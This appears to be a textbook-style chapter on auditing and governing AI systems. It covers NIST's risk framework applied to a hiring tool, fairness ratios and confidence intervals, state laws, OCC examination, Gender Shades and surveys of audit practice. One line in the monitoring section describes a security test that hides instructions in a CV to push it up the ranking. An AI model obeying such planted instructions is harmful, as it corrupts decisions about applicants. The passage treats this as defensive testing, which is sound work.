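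The fairness test comes under Measure 2.11. The suggestions in NIST's *Measure* include checking overlapping groups, such as older women, and inputs that may reveal group membership, such as a postcode. The second check is difficult. The law review article *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* warns that software is likely to find stand-ins for poor health or possible pregnancy that the employer cannot recognise.

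The analyst runs the tool on 100 past applications from women and 100 from men. It places 51 of the women and 60 of the men in the part of the list that recruiters will read.

All women = (51/100) ÷ (60/100) = 0.85

This is above the company's limit. But the tool has selected only six of the 20 women over 50, compared with 45 of the other 80 women.

Women over 50 = (6/20) ÷ (60/100) = 0.50

Other women = (45/80) ÷ (60/100) = 0.94

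The older group is small, and one more selection would raise its ratio to 0.58, so the analyst might ask for more data. The company records all three ratios. It must also decide whether the 0.80 limit applies to women over 50, which it had not considered when setting it. The Playbook recommends that organisations define the acceptable difference and the response to a larger one, but it leaves both choices to them.

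In Manage 1.1, the company decides whether to go ahead with the tool. According to NIST's *Manage*, standard practice is to weigh the system's risks formally against its benefits and ask whether AI is the right solution. The company records its decision and reasons. NIST's options for a serious risk are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The company could mitigate it by sending the tool back to the vendor for retraining, avoid it by dropping the tool, or transfer it through a contract that makes the vendor pay for any discrimination claims. The contract would protect the company's money, but it wouldn't make the older women any more likely to get an interview.

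If the tool goes into use, Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that covers feedback, appeals, overrides, incidents, changes to the system and its retirement. The company writes that the analyst will repeat her test every three months, that recruiters may interview someone with a low rank, and that applicants can appeal to a named manager. It also has to decide what result would make it switch the tool off, which is harder. NIST (2026) reports that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring AI after deployment are still at an early stage.

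### Profiles, and the one for generative AI

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. NIST gives a hiring profile as an example. An organisation can also write a "current profile" of how it manages AI risks and a "target profile" of how it wants to manage them, then plan how to get from one to the other. If the logistics company wants to start recording when recruiters overrule the ranking, comparing the two profiles will show that it needs a procedure and someone to run it.

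NIST prescribes no template, so profiles vary widely in scale. In a NIST presentation, Dunietz contrasts a profile for one bank's use of facial recognition on new customers with profiles for whole fields such as criminal justice. The US State Department has written one on human rights. Some versions of the framework are more specific than the original. The compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026) describes one for financial services, released in February 2026 with input from 108 financial institutions, which attaches control objectives to each function. For hiring, *Updated Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, uses the same four functions for its governance advice.

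NIST's own Generative AI Profile dates from July 26, 2024, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the agency's web page on the project, traces it partly to an executive order of October 2023. The law firm behind Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) explains that it deals with risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the profile's 12 risks, which run in alphabetical order, not by seriousness:

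- information that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that the system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts, chiefly from heavy computing
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, which includes people's excessive trust in a system
- damage to information integrity, such as the spread of disinformation
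- weaker information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- problems in the value chain, where a product contains other companies' models or data

If the logistics company's software used a language model to summarise CVs, confabulation could put an invented qualification or a wrong date in a summary. The value chain would matter too, because the vendor might have built on another firm's model without knowing what data went into it. The profile adds suggested actions for such cases, and these are also voluntary.

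### Why the framework is not an audit standard

An outside auditor would struggle to certify that the logistics company complies with the AI RMF, because the framework's 72 subcategories are not requirements. The company could skip the fairness test and still truthfully say that it uses the framework.

She would also find no pass mark. Under Measure 2.11, the company should evaluate fairness and document the results, whatever they are. Measure 2.6, on safety, does require the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's risk tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance. If the company had chosen 0.70 instead of 0.80 as its minimum impact ratio, a tool that scored 0.75 would have been acceptable. NIST tells organisations to follow any limits that already exist in law or in their industry, and otherwise to define a "reasonable" tolerance. It also says that development and deployment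 should stop when a risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already happening, but the company still has to recognise that it has reached that point.

The framework also doesn't set out how to conduct an audit. An audit standard would normally specify who is qualified to do the work, how much evidence is enough and what form the conclusion takes. NIST doesn't prescribe an auditor or an opinion, so it sets no level of assurance. It doesn't require publication either. The Playbook suggests having a policy on the public disclosure of audits, impact assessments and test results, but an organization could follow that suggestion and still disclose very little.

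More modestly, the auditor could check whether the analyst repeated her test every three months and whether the chief operating officer saw the results. This would hold the company to its own promises, but it has the same weakness as a SMACTR audit, because the company wrote those promises. A legislature or a large customer could address this weakness by making some subcategories compulsory, setting a threshold and naming who must check.

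### Is the flexibility worth it?

The best argument for leaving thresholds open is that no single threshold would suit every use. An error rate that hardly matters in film recommendations could be disastrous in a cancer test, and a hospital already has medical rules to follow. The science is also unsettled, so if NIST had fixed a fairness metric in 2023, companies might have spent years improving their scores on a poor measure. Leaving thresholds open also let NIST respond to the spread of generative AI with a new profile 18 months later, without rewriting the framework. Small companies can start with the few subcategories they have the staff for.

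The framework is voluntary, but its recommendations can be extensive. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the privacy campaigners at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), interprets the Measure function as a call for regular testing of safety, security, fairness and more. A company that followed all the suggestions under Measure 2.11 would learn much more about its hiring software than one that calculated a single ratio.

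But the organisation that sets the risk tolerance is usually not the one that suffers when things go wrong. The logistics company decides how many suitable older women it is willing to overlook, without having to consult them. A company that doesn't much care what it finds can also choose the easiest subcategories. NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself give organisations the right incentives. *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), from the federal government's AI advisory committee (NAIAC), argues that protecting civil rights also requires regulators with the technical capacity to investigate discrimination on their own initiative, and the budget and staff to enforce the law. There was also no proof in 2023 that the framework worked, and NIST left the evaluation of its effectiveness to later projects.

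The case for flexibility is convincing for thresholds but much weaker for disclosure. A bank and a hospital could choose different tolerances and still publish them with their test results, so that outsiders could question both. NIST points out that transparency costs money and that companies need to protect proprietary information. Those concerns may justify keeping a model's details secret, but they are a poor reason to hide a ratio of 0.50 from the people applying for the job.

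## The NIST framework in use: adoption, legal weight and the 2026 revision

An organisation can follow the AI RMF without telling anyone, so most evidence of who uses it comes from organisations that choose to talk about it. Some of the companies in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had built the framework into their processes. The State Department and a group of financial institutions have helped to adapt it, though a bank that comments on a draft may never use the finished document. Some large organisations clearly take the framework seriously, but we can't tell from these examples how widely it is used.

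Surveys of adoption are hard to interpret because each organisation chooses its own subcategories. Suppose that 60 of 100 employers tell a pollster they use the AI RMF, but 45 of them have only written policies under Govern and the other 15 have tested their software for fairness. The reported adoption rate would be 60%, four times the share that had done fairness tests. An adoption percentage is best ignored unless it comes with details of whom the researchers asked, how many replied and which subcategories the respondents had carried out.

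None of these examples shows that using the framework reduces harm. Comparing companies that use it with those that don't wouldn't settle the question, because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt it. A better study would follow similar companies that adopted it at different times and measure the same outcome throughout, such as the impact ratio of their hiring. The number of complaints would be a poor measure, because a company that opens an appeals channel, as NIST recommends, may record more complaints while treating people better.

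### How voluntary guidance gains legal weight

Some states give companies a legal reason to follow NIST's advice. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk.

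If the logistics company from the earlier example operated in Texas, its records could therefore help it in a dispute with the attorney general. The act also requires intent, which a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove, so the ratio of 0.50 for women over 50 would not by itself show that the company had broken this law. The company would still have to comply with federal employment law.

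Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, relied on NIST more heavily. Employers and other deployers of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to run a risk management programme, and the act named the latest version of the AI RMF as one standard for judging that programme. A company that found and fixed a violation could also use its compliance with the framework as part of a defence. Legislators later postponed the start date from February to June 30, 2026, and businesses continued to press for a rewrite, so these provisions may have changed.

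Such defences have a sensible purpose, because without them a company might avoid testing its software for fear that a bad result would be used against it. But the AI RMF has no pass mark, and it is unclear how an attorney general would decide that a company "substantially" complies with 72 optional subcategories. A company with well-kept records but a weak fairness test could still argue that it does.

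Public buyers can avoid this vagueness by writing their own terms. In September 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare guidelines for buying generative AI that build on the NIST framework, among other sources. An agency can turn a suggestion into a contract term that specifies a minimum impact ratio, a test date and a right to see the results. A vendor that refuses may lose the sale, but such terms do not help people whose employer or landlord bought the same product privately.

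### What a bank examiner can ask

Bank examiners can make a bank explain its software in detail, which a rejected loan applicant usually can't do. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for examiners who review how banks use "super intelligence" (SI), the federal government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative systems and to agents, which are software that can act by itself. Separate OCC guidance covers older kinds of models.

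The OCC's authority comes from banking law, so a bank can't ignore the OCC as it could ignore NIST. Examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The OCC can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or, in serious cases, remove the people responsible. This is much closer to accountability as Bovens defines it than anything in the AI RMF, because the bank has to answer to a forum that can impose consequences.

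The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented bank that uses AI to handle loan applications.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Can it refuse a loan, or only recommend a refusal? |
| Risk | What happens if it fails | How many people would lose credit if it misread incomes for a week? |
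| Control | Safeguards against wrong or unauthorised actions | Which refusals does an employee check? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Which executive is responsible for its decisions? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures and recovers | Can staff process applications with the system switched off? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | What did the internal auditors find, and what changed afterwards? |

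Examiners can expect stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, even if the software is simple. A crude program with permission to move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. The last pillar also solves a problem that SMACTR left open, because a bank's internal auditors know that an outsider with legal powers may read their report.

But the framework guides examiners' judgment and does not bind banks. It sets no numerical limits for unfair outcomes and does not require banks to define a separate appetite for SI risk. The OCC also supports the reasonable adoption of SI and used SI to help write the framework, which a human then reviewed and approved. An agency can competently supervise a technology it promotes, but the two aims may conflict when an examiner has to decide whether a popular product should stop.

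The public also learns little from the process, because examination reports are confidential. A bank might have to correct its loan software without applicants finding out. In July 2025 the OCC also instructed its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact, which occurs when rules that look neutral disadvantage a protected group. An examiner could therefore ask a bank detailed questions about how it controls its software without asking whether the software has a disparate impact, which an impact ratio is supposed to measure.

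### Monitoring a system after launch

NIST's guidance on deployed systems is at an earlier stage than the OCC's powers to inspect them. A NIST report of 2026 on post-deployment monitoring divides the work into six categories. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, turn each category into a type of audit. For the logistics company's CV-ranking tool, they would mean roughly the following:

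- Functional: the analyst checks whether the rankings are still accurate when applicants' CVs start to look different from the ones in the training data.
- Operational: the IT department checks the infrastructure around the model, for instance whether the system that collects applications has lost any.
- Human-AI interaction: the company finds out whether recruiters understand the rankings or simply trust them.
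- Safety and security: a tester tries to push a weak CV to the top by hiding instructions in its text.
- Compliance: a lawyer compares the tool's use with employment law and the company's own policy.
- Large-scale impact: researchers look at what happens to workers when many employers use the same product.

The first two are the most familiar to engineers. Vadlamani and colleagues know of no good benchmarks for the third and think it is unclear where an evaluator should start. The logistics company could use its own records to check compliance, but on its own it couldn't do much about the last category, because it has no access to other employers' decisions.

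Vadlamani and colleagues also argue that auditors need to agree on a precise criterion before they collect data. Their example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the software was fair by a different measure, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of reoffending in every group. More data would not have settled which definition of fairness a court should prefer.

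Once the auditor has a criterion, Vadlamani and colleagues treat monitoring as a statistical problem: how likely is it that the system is violating the limit, given noisy and incomplete evidence? The logistics company's own test shows why this matters. The tool selected 6 of 20 women over 50 and 60 of 100 men, which gave a ratio of 0.50. A standard approximation for the uncertainty, using the logarithm of the ratio, gives:

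Standard error = √(1/6 − 1/20 + 1/60 − 1/100) ≈ 0.351

95% confidence interval = 0.50 × e^(±1.96 × 0.351) ≈ 0.25 to 0.995

So the first test is compatible both with a tool that treats the two groups almost equally and with one that selects older women at a quarter of the men's rate. If the analyst repeats the test every three months on new applicants and the selection rates stay the same, after a year she will have data on 80 older women and 400 men. The standard error will halve, and the interval will narrow to between 0.35 and 0.71, which is entirely below the company's limit of 0.80.

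This calculation assumes that the vendor hasn't changed the tool during the year, which is doubtful for commercial software. A company that waits for statistical certainty may also have unfairly rejected dozens of older women by then. It could decide in advance to investigate after one bad quarter and to suspend the tool after two, but NIST leaves that choice to the company.

When something goes wrong, the developer, the deployer and the user may each hold part of the evidence. If the vendor of the CV tool keeps no logs, for example, nobody may be able to reconstruct why it rejected someone. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting in May 2026, at which more than 400 participants discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse and malfunction. NIST lists collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and clarifying who is responsible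 for what as future work, so these basic matters are still being settled more than three years after the AI RMF came out.

### The instruction to revise the framework

According to NIST's website, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 to ask NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", and a revised version is in progress.

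How much the framework changes depends on how broadly NIST interprets the three subjects. The clearest candidate for revision is Govern 3, a category in version 1.0 that gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when an organisation manages AI risks. NIST could delete those words and keep the fairness test in Measure 2.11. On a broader reading, it might also remove the original summary's warning that AI systems can amplify "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", or the subcategory on the environmental impact of training models. The Generative AI Profile could also change, since it covers disinformation and environmental impacts.

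The 2020 act that commissioned the framework limits how far the deletions can go. It lists fairness and bias among the aspects of trustworthy AI that NIST has to define, and the Action Plan cannot amend a statute. But Congress did not specify how much space fairness should get or what tests NIST should suggest, so a short and vague treatment might satisfy the act.

While the revision was under way, NIST also began to extend the framework to critical infrastructure. In *Concept Note*, dated April 7, Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose a profile for operators that use AI in office computing, industrial control systems and other equipment that controls physical processes. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names energy, water and transport as examples and invites people from these industries to help write the profile, which would describe specific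 practices that operators should consider. A water company might use it to decide when software may adjust a pump without an engineer's approval. The profile would be voluntary unless a regulator adopted it.

### From "AI" to "SI"

The framework's name is changing as well. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law permits, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order applies to new reports, websites and policy documents, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

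The new term covers the same technology. Wiley notes that SI, as used in the order, includes everything that meets the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A program that ranks CVs for warehouse supervisors is therefore SI. The term is confusing because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people in almost every field. "SI" in a federal document does not necessarily refer to such a system.

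The definition may change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition of SI. Wiley warns that the order may have further effects if federal terms start to differ from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

NIST's website shows the transition. The day after the order, the agency updated its topic page on AI under the title *Super intelligence* (2017), though the menu still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft on attacks against machine learning as an "SI report".

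On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which it describes as the successor to the AI RMF 1.0, and asked for public comments. An illustration on the announcement names Govern, Measure, Manage and Map as elements of the framework, so the four functions appear to survive at least as headings. Most of what matters for an audit is at a lower level. A useful comparison of the two versions would start with whether organisations should still:

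- record whom a system may affect and how people will use it (Map 1.1)
- involve independent assessors or experts who did not build it (Measure 1.3)
- evaluate fairness and document the results (Measure 2.11)

Changes in these places could make a large difference to the hiring tool even if every heading stayed the same. NIST could also drop the disputed vocabulary while asking for stricter tests.

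The renaming also creates an ambiguity in state laws. Colorado's 2024 act refers to the latest version of the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework". Once NIST finishes version 2.0, a company might argue that the act now refers to that version despite its new name, while an attorney general might reply that legislators meant the document they had read. If the new version covered discrimination less, the company's interpretation would let it defend itself under an anti-discrimination law with a framework that hardly mentions the subject. State legislators could prevent this by naming a dated edition or listing the tests they want.

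### Is the revision an improvement?

The Action Plan presents the deletions as protecting free speech and argues that AI systems should pursue objective truth, not social engineering. There is a reasonable concern behind this, because people disagree about what counts as misinformation, and official guidance that treats it as a risk may encourage developers to suppress lawful opinions, especially if they hope for government contracts. An elected administration is also entitled to set priorities for an agency that reports to it. A framework without politically contested language might appeal to companies that distrusted the original, and discrimination would remain illegal whatever NIST writes.

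However, the framework exists to help organisations notice risks, and they are less likely to look for a risk it no longer mentions. The people most likely to be harmed have little say in what a company tests, so a suggestion from NIST may be the only reason the company checks results for older women separately. NIST had also not yet consulted anyone about the new version when the instruction listed the subjects to remove. It built version 1.0 through workshops and two public drafts, and much of its authority with companies and foreign governments depends on their belief that its advice follows from evidence. If each administration deletes what it dislikes, companies with long planning cycles will have less reason to build their procedures around the framework.

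The free speech argument is strongest for misinformation, where a government body could influence what people can say. It has little bearing on climate change, because an operator can measure and report a data centre's electricity use without endorsing any policy. On diversity, the two sides may be talking about different things. A company can reasonably object to advice about the make-up of its workforce and still want to know if its software selects older women at half the rate of men.

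## Gender Shades and a survey of 341 audits: when outside audits lead to change

Unlike a bank examiner, who can order a bank to change its software, an uninvited auditor can only publish what she finds. This has sometimes been enough to get a product changed. In the best-known case, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and within months the three companies that sold them released better versions.

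### Three products and 1,270 politicians

Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++, offered gender classification as part of larger face analysis packages that other businesses could build into their own apps. None of the three said in its documentation how well its classifier did on existing tests.

Those tests would not have revealed much anyway. In IJB-A, a collection of faces that NIST released in 2015, about 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many female politicians, and together they cover both ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist sorted the faces by the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale,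 which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each includes people of many shades.

They ran the portraits through the three products in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software misclassified.

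| Group | Share of the portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The overall error is an average of the four groups, weighted by their size, so it depends heavily on whose photographs are in the test. For IBM:

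With the parliamentarians = 0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1%

With the mix of people in IJB-A = 0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1%

The second figure is an illustration, since it assumes that each group's error rate would stay the same on different photographs. But it shows how a company could truthfully report a 5% error rate for a product that misclassified a third of darker-skinned women.

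Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the result, because the portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. The pattern was the same in the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent and showed people of many skin types. Every face that Microsoft's system misclassified in that group belonged to a darker-skinned woman. They did not conclude that skin colour alone was responsible, since face shape, or ways of presenting as a woman that were rare in the training data, might also have mattered.

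The audit covered only one task, used only the labels "male" and "female" because the products did, and did not examine any app or its users. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so the audit was not wholly independent of one of its targets, but how Microsoft's product ranked matters much less here than the gap all three products shared.

### The re-test

Gender Shades released its results much as security researchers disclose software flaws. The three companies received the paper on December 19, 2017, with all company names removed, which gave them time to respond. The *New York Times* reported the findings on February 9, 2018, and the published paper named all three companies.

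In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. They used the same portraits, which the companies had not received, and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error for everyone, 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
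| Face++ | Yes | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions. Error rates fell overall as well as for darker-skinned women, so the gains did not come at other people's expense. IBM's software still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women, however. The company had published its own, much lower figure of 3.5%, from a replication of the audit that counted only the cases in which the software was at least 99% confident. Leaving out less certain cases can lower the measured error rate without any improvement in the software.

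### Would the companies have improved anyway?

Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect control group because nobody had tested them in 2017, so there is no baseline. They might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them deliberately rather than at random, picking Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades and Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police.

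The timing is better evidence that the audit led to the changes. IBM released its new version 66 days after the companies received the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii followed after about six months. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Three competitors probably didn't decide independently to fix the same flaw in the same half-year, although 66 days is so short that IBM may already have been working on an update.

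The pattern of the improvements is weak evidence that the companies were responding to the audit. Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women and least for lighter-skinned men, but the error for lighter-skinned men was already below 1%, so any general upgrade would have helped the other groups more.

Kairos's chief executive had written about the audit and seemed to take the problem seriously, but the company's product still failed on more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each. The result for Kairos fits this, since the company knew of the problem but its own error rate had not appeared in the press. Kairos was also a small firm with less money to spend on a fix.

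The audit probably caused at least some of the improvement in the three products. We can't tell from the study how much, or whether naming companies works in general.

### What happened to the products

More varied training data appear to account for much of the drop in error rates, but collecting them caused a new problem. IBM assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr. The photographs had permissive copyright licences, but the people in them had never agreed to help train facial recognition. An auditor who measures only error rates would record the improvement and miss the lack of consent.

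Face recognition still made more mistakes on some racial groups after gender classification improved. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms, including some that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, these wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. A false match can lead the police to the wrong person.

The largest changes came in June 2020, after the protests for racial equality in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon stopped police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law regulating the technology. Campaigners and politicians had by then been citing Gender Shades for two years, including Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling to the police and Kamala Harris, then a senator, in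 letters to federal agencies. The audit contributed to the pressure, but the companies gave up sales only after mass protests. Accuracy was also not the only objection to police use, because a system that recognises everyone equally well is a more effective tool of surveillance.

### The 341 papers

Gender Shades may be unusual. Birhane and colleagues looked for the effects of audits across the whole field and concluded that few academic audits lead to comparable changes.

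The survey covers 341 papers from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers found mostly by going through the proceedings of conferences on computing and society. For larger collections, they searched titles for words such as "audit", "bias" and "fairness". If a word returned more than 500 results in the biggest of these collections, they read only the first 500. They left out journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, as well as most economics and sociology.

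Not all 341 papers in the survey are audits. Of the 337 with abstracts, 212 examine a product, model or algorithm, 46 examine a dataset, and 64 are about auditing itself, for instance proposals for new methods. Only 15 are what Birhane and colleagues call ecosystem audits, which look at the people and institutions around a system. In one of these, researchers held workshops with families and front-line workers affected by child welfare software. Only 14% of the abstracts about products mention accountability, compared with a third of those about ecosystems.

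Birhane and colleagues then read reports and websites from prominent auditors outside universities. Some of the consequences they found are below.

| Who audits | Examples | A reported consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | The 341 papers | The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used dataset, withdrew it |
| Journalists | ProPublica, The Markup | The end of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients |
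| Campaign groups | American Civil Liberties Union, Electronic Frontier Foundation | An injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined for disabled people in Idaho |
| Regulators | UK Information Commissioner's Office | A £12.7 million fine for TikTok for misusing children's data |
| Law firms | Foxglove, AWO, Luminos.Law | The UK Home Office stopped using an algorithm to sort visa applications |
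| Consultancies | ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI | The hiring company HireVue dropped facial analysis, though only after an outside complaint |

According to the survey, journalists had the most effect, and campaign groups were also effective, often by going to court. Of the three law firms, Foxglove is a non-profit that took on the visa case for the people affected. The other two mainly advise clients, and Luminos.Law advertises much of its work as confidential.

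### What the consequential audits had in common

The clearest pattern is that auditors got more done when they named a company or agency, described a particular harm and said what should change. A company can ignore a paper about bias in image classifiers generally more easily than an error rate of 34.7% next to its own name. ORCAA's audit of HireVue was paid for by HireVue, which also set its scope. Critics found the report too general to support any demand and accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results. HireVue announced that it would change its practices after EPIC, a privacy campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

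Successful auditors also tended to work with or for the people the system had harmed. They used a broader range of methods than most academics, including interviews, public records requests and forensic analysis of devices. They also planned how to use their results, whereas many academics stopped after measuring something and publishing it.

Birhane and colleagues consider the type of auditor and the timing of the audit less important than its goals, scope and communication. This is a little hard to reconcile with their own finding that journalists and campaigners did best. Perhaps those groups succeed because they are more likely to have a specific target and a demand, in which case academics could copy them. But reporters follow up tips from the public, and campaign groups go to court when they think they have a good case, so both may be picking systems that were already in trouble. In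 a lawsuit, the judge also has to decide to stop the system, and the audit is only part of the evidence.

Specific demands also have a drawback. An auditor who asks for a lower error rate for darker-skinned women may get it without anyone addressing the wider question of who should be using facial recognition.

### What the public record leaves out

Suppose a consultancy carries out 50 confidential audits and its clients fix the problems in 20 cases, while a newspaper publishes ten investigations and three lead to change. The consultancy has the higher success rate, 40% against 30%, but public records would show only the newspaper's three successes. Birhane and colleagues therefore describe the impact of much consulting work as unclear, rather than concluding that it had none.

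Auditors also write the public record of their own work. Campaign groups and law firms are likely to feature their victories on their websites, and Birhane and colleagues chose these organisations partly for their prominence. They counted effects generously, including media coverage of a neglected harm. They do not say how many of the 341 papers led to a change, so their study cannot give a success rate for academic audits. A paper from 2022 had also hardly had time to produce results when the study was done.

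The study lists a £17 million fine for Clearview AI among the UK regulator's achievements, but in the announcement it cites, the regulator stated only a provisional intention to fine the company.

The observations about specificity are plausible and agree with the history of Gender Shades, but they come from a collection of well-known cases without a comparison group. A stronger study would sample audits when they are published, record their features, and check a few years later what had happened to the audited systems.

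### A small profession with many tools

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) compiled a list of 438 people and 189 organisations connected with AI audits, surveyed the group and interviewed ten leading figures. One of the ten, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, told them that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point".

Only 56 of the survey's 152 respondents had taken part in an audit of an AI system. Twelve described themselves as internal auditors, 16 as contractors and 11 as independent of the company they examined. Seven percent of respondents, at most about 11 people, used a standardised framework.

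In practice, the types of auditor were hard to separate. The recruitment company pymetrics paid two academics, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, to audit its candidate-screening software. They examined the code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results, which most contractors don't do. But several pymetrics employees were co-authors, and other researchers objected in an open letter when the company marketed the study as a third-party audit.

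Costanza-Chock and colleagues note that many audits were mainly quantitative and did not involve the people affected by AI systems or consider the setting in which people used the software. Their survey recorded the views of 65 advocates but did not count affected people as a group. They recommend involving those most likely to be harmed, telling people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and setting up a standard way to report harm. They also want the law to require independent audits against clear standards, with disclosure of the main findings and perhaps accreditation for auditors.

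More than 65% of survey respondents lacked accountability, defined as a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems by a set date. Ojewale and colleagues cite this figure in their study of audit tools, which include software, checklists and databases. They sorted 390 tools, collected in 2022 and 2023, by the audit stage where each is useful. The counts for the stages add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages.

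| Stage | What an auditor can do with the tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems to audit and people they have hurt | 43 |
| Standards | Decide what the system should be judged against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's data or models | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather data without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure accuracy, fairness and so on | 116 |
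| Audit communication | Present the results to others | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise a response | 13 |

The tools for standards are less useful than their number suggests, since 75 of them are statements of principle and similar documents. Ojewale and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners, in which one auditor at a campaign group asked, "What are we auditing for?" Practitioners said that many standards were too vague, while the more practical ones dealt too narrowly with fairness.

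Counting tools is a rough way to measure what auditors need. The shortage of communication tools may not be a serious obstacle, since auditors can contact reporters without special software, and several practitioners named money as a bigger problem. The shortage of tools for finding harms seems more important. Outsiders can't audit a system they have never heard of, and databases of AI incidents usually record harm only after it has happened.

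Auditors also often struggled to get data. Companies had built three quarters of the tools for controlled access, and some auditors suspected that the companies would show only what suited them. Collecting data independently carries legal risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its political advertising with data donated by users. It suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but withdrew the claim after the commission said it was wrong. One journalist still preferred to work without company cooperation, arguing that "inside access can actually be a trap" and that the outputs are what affect people.

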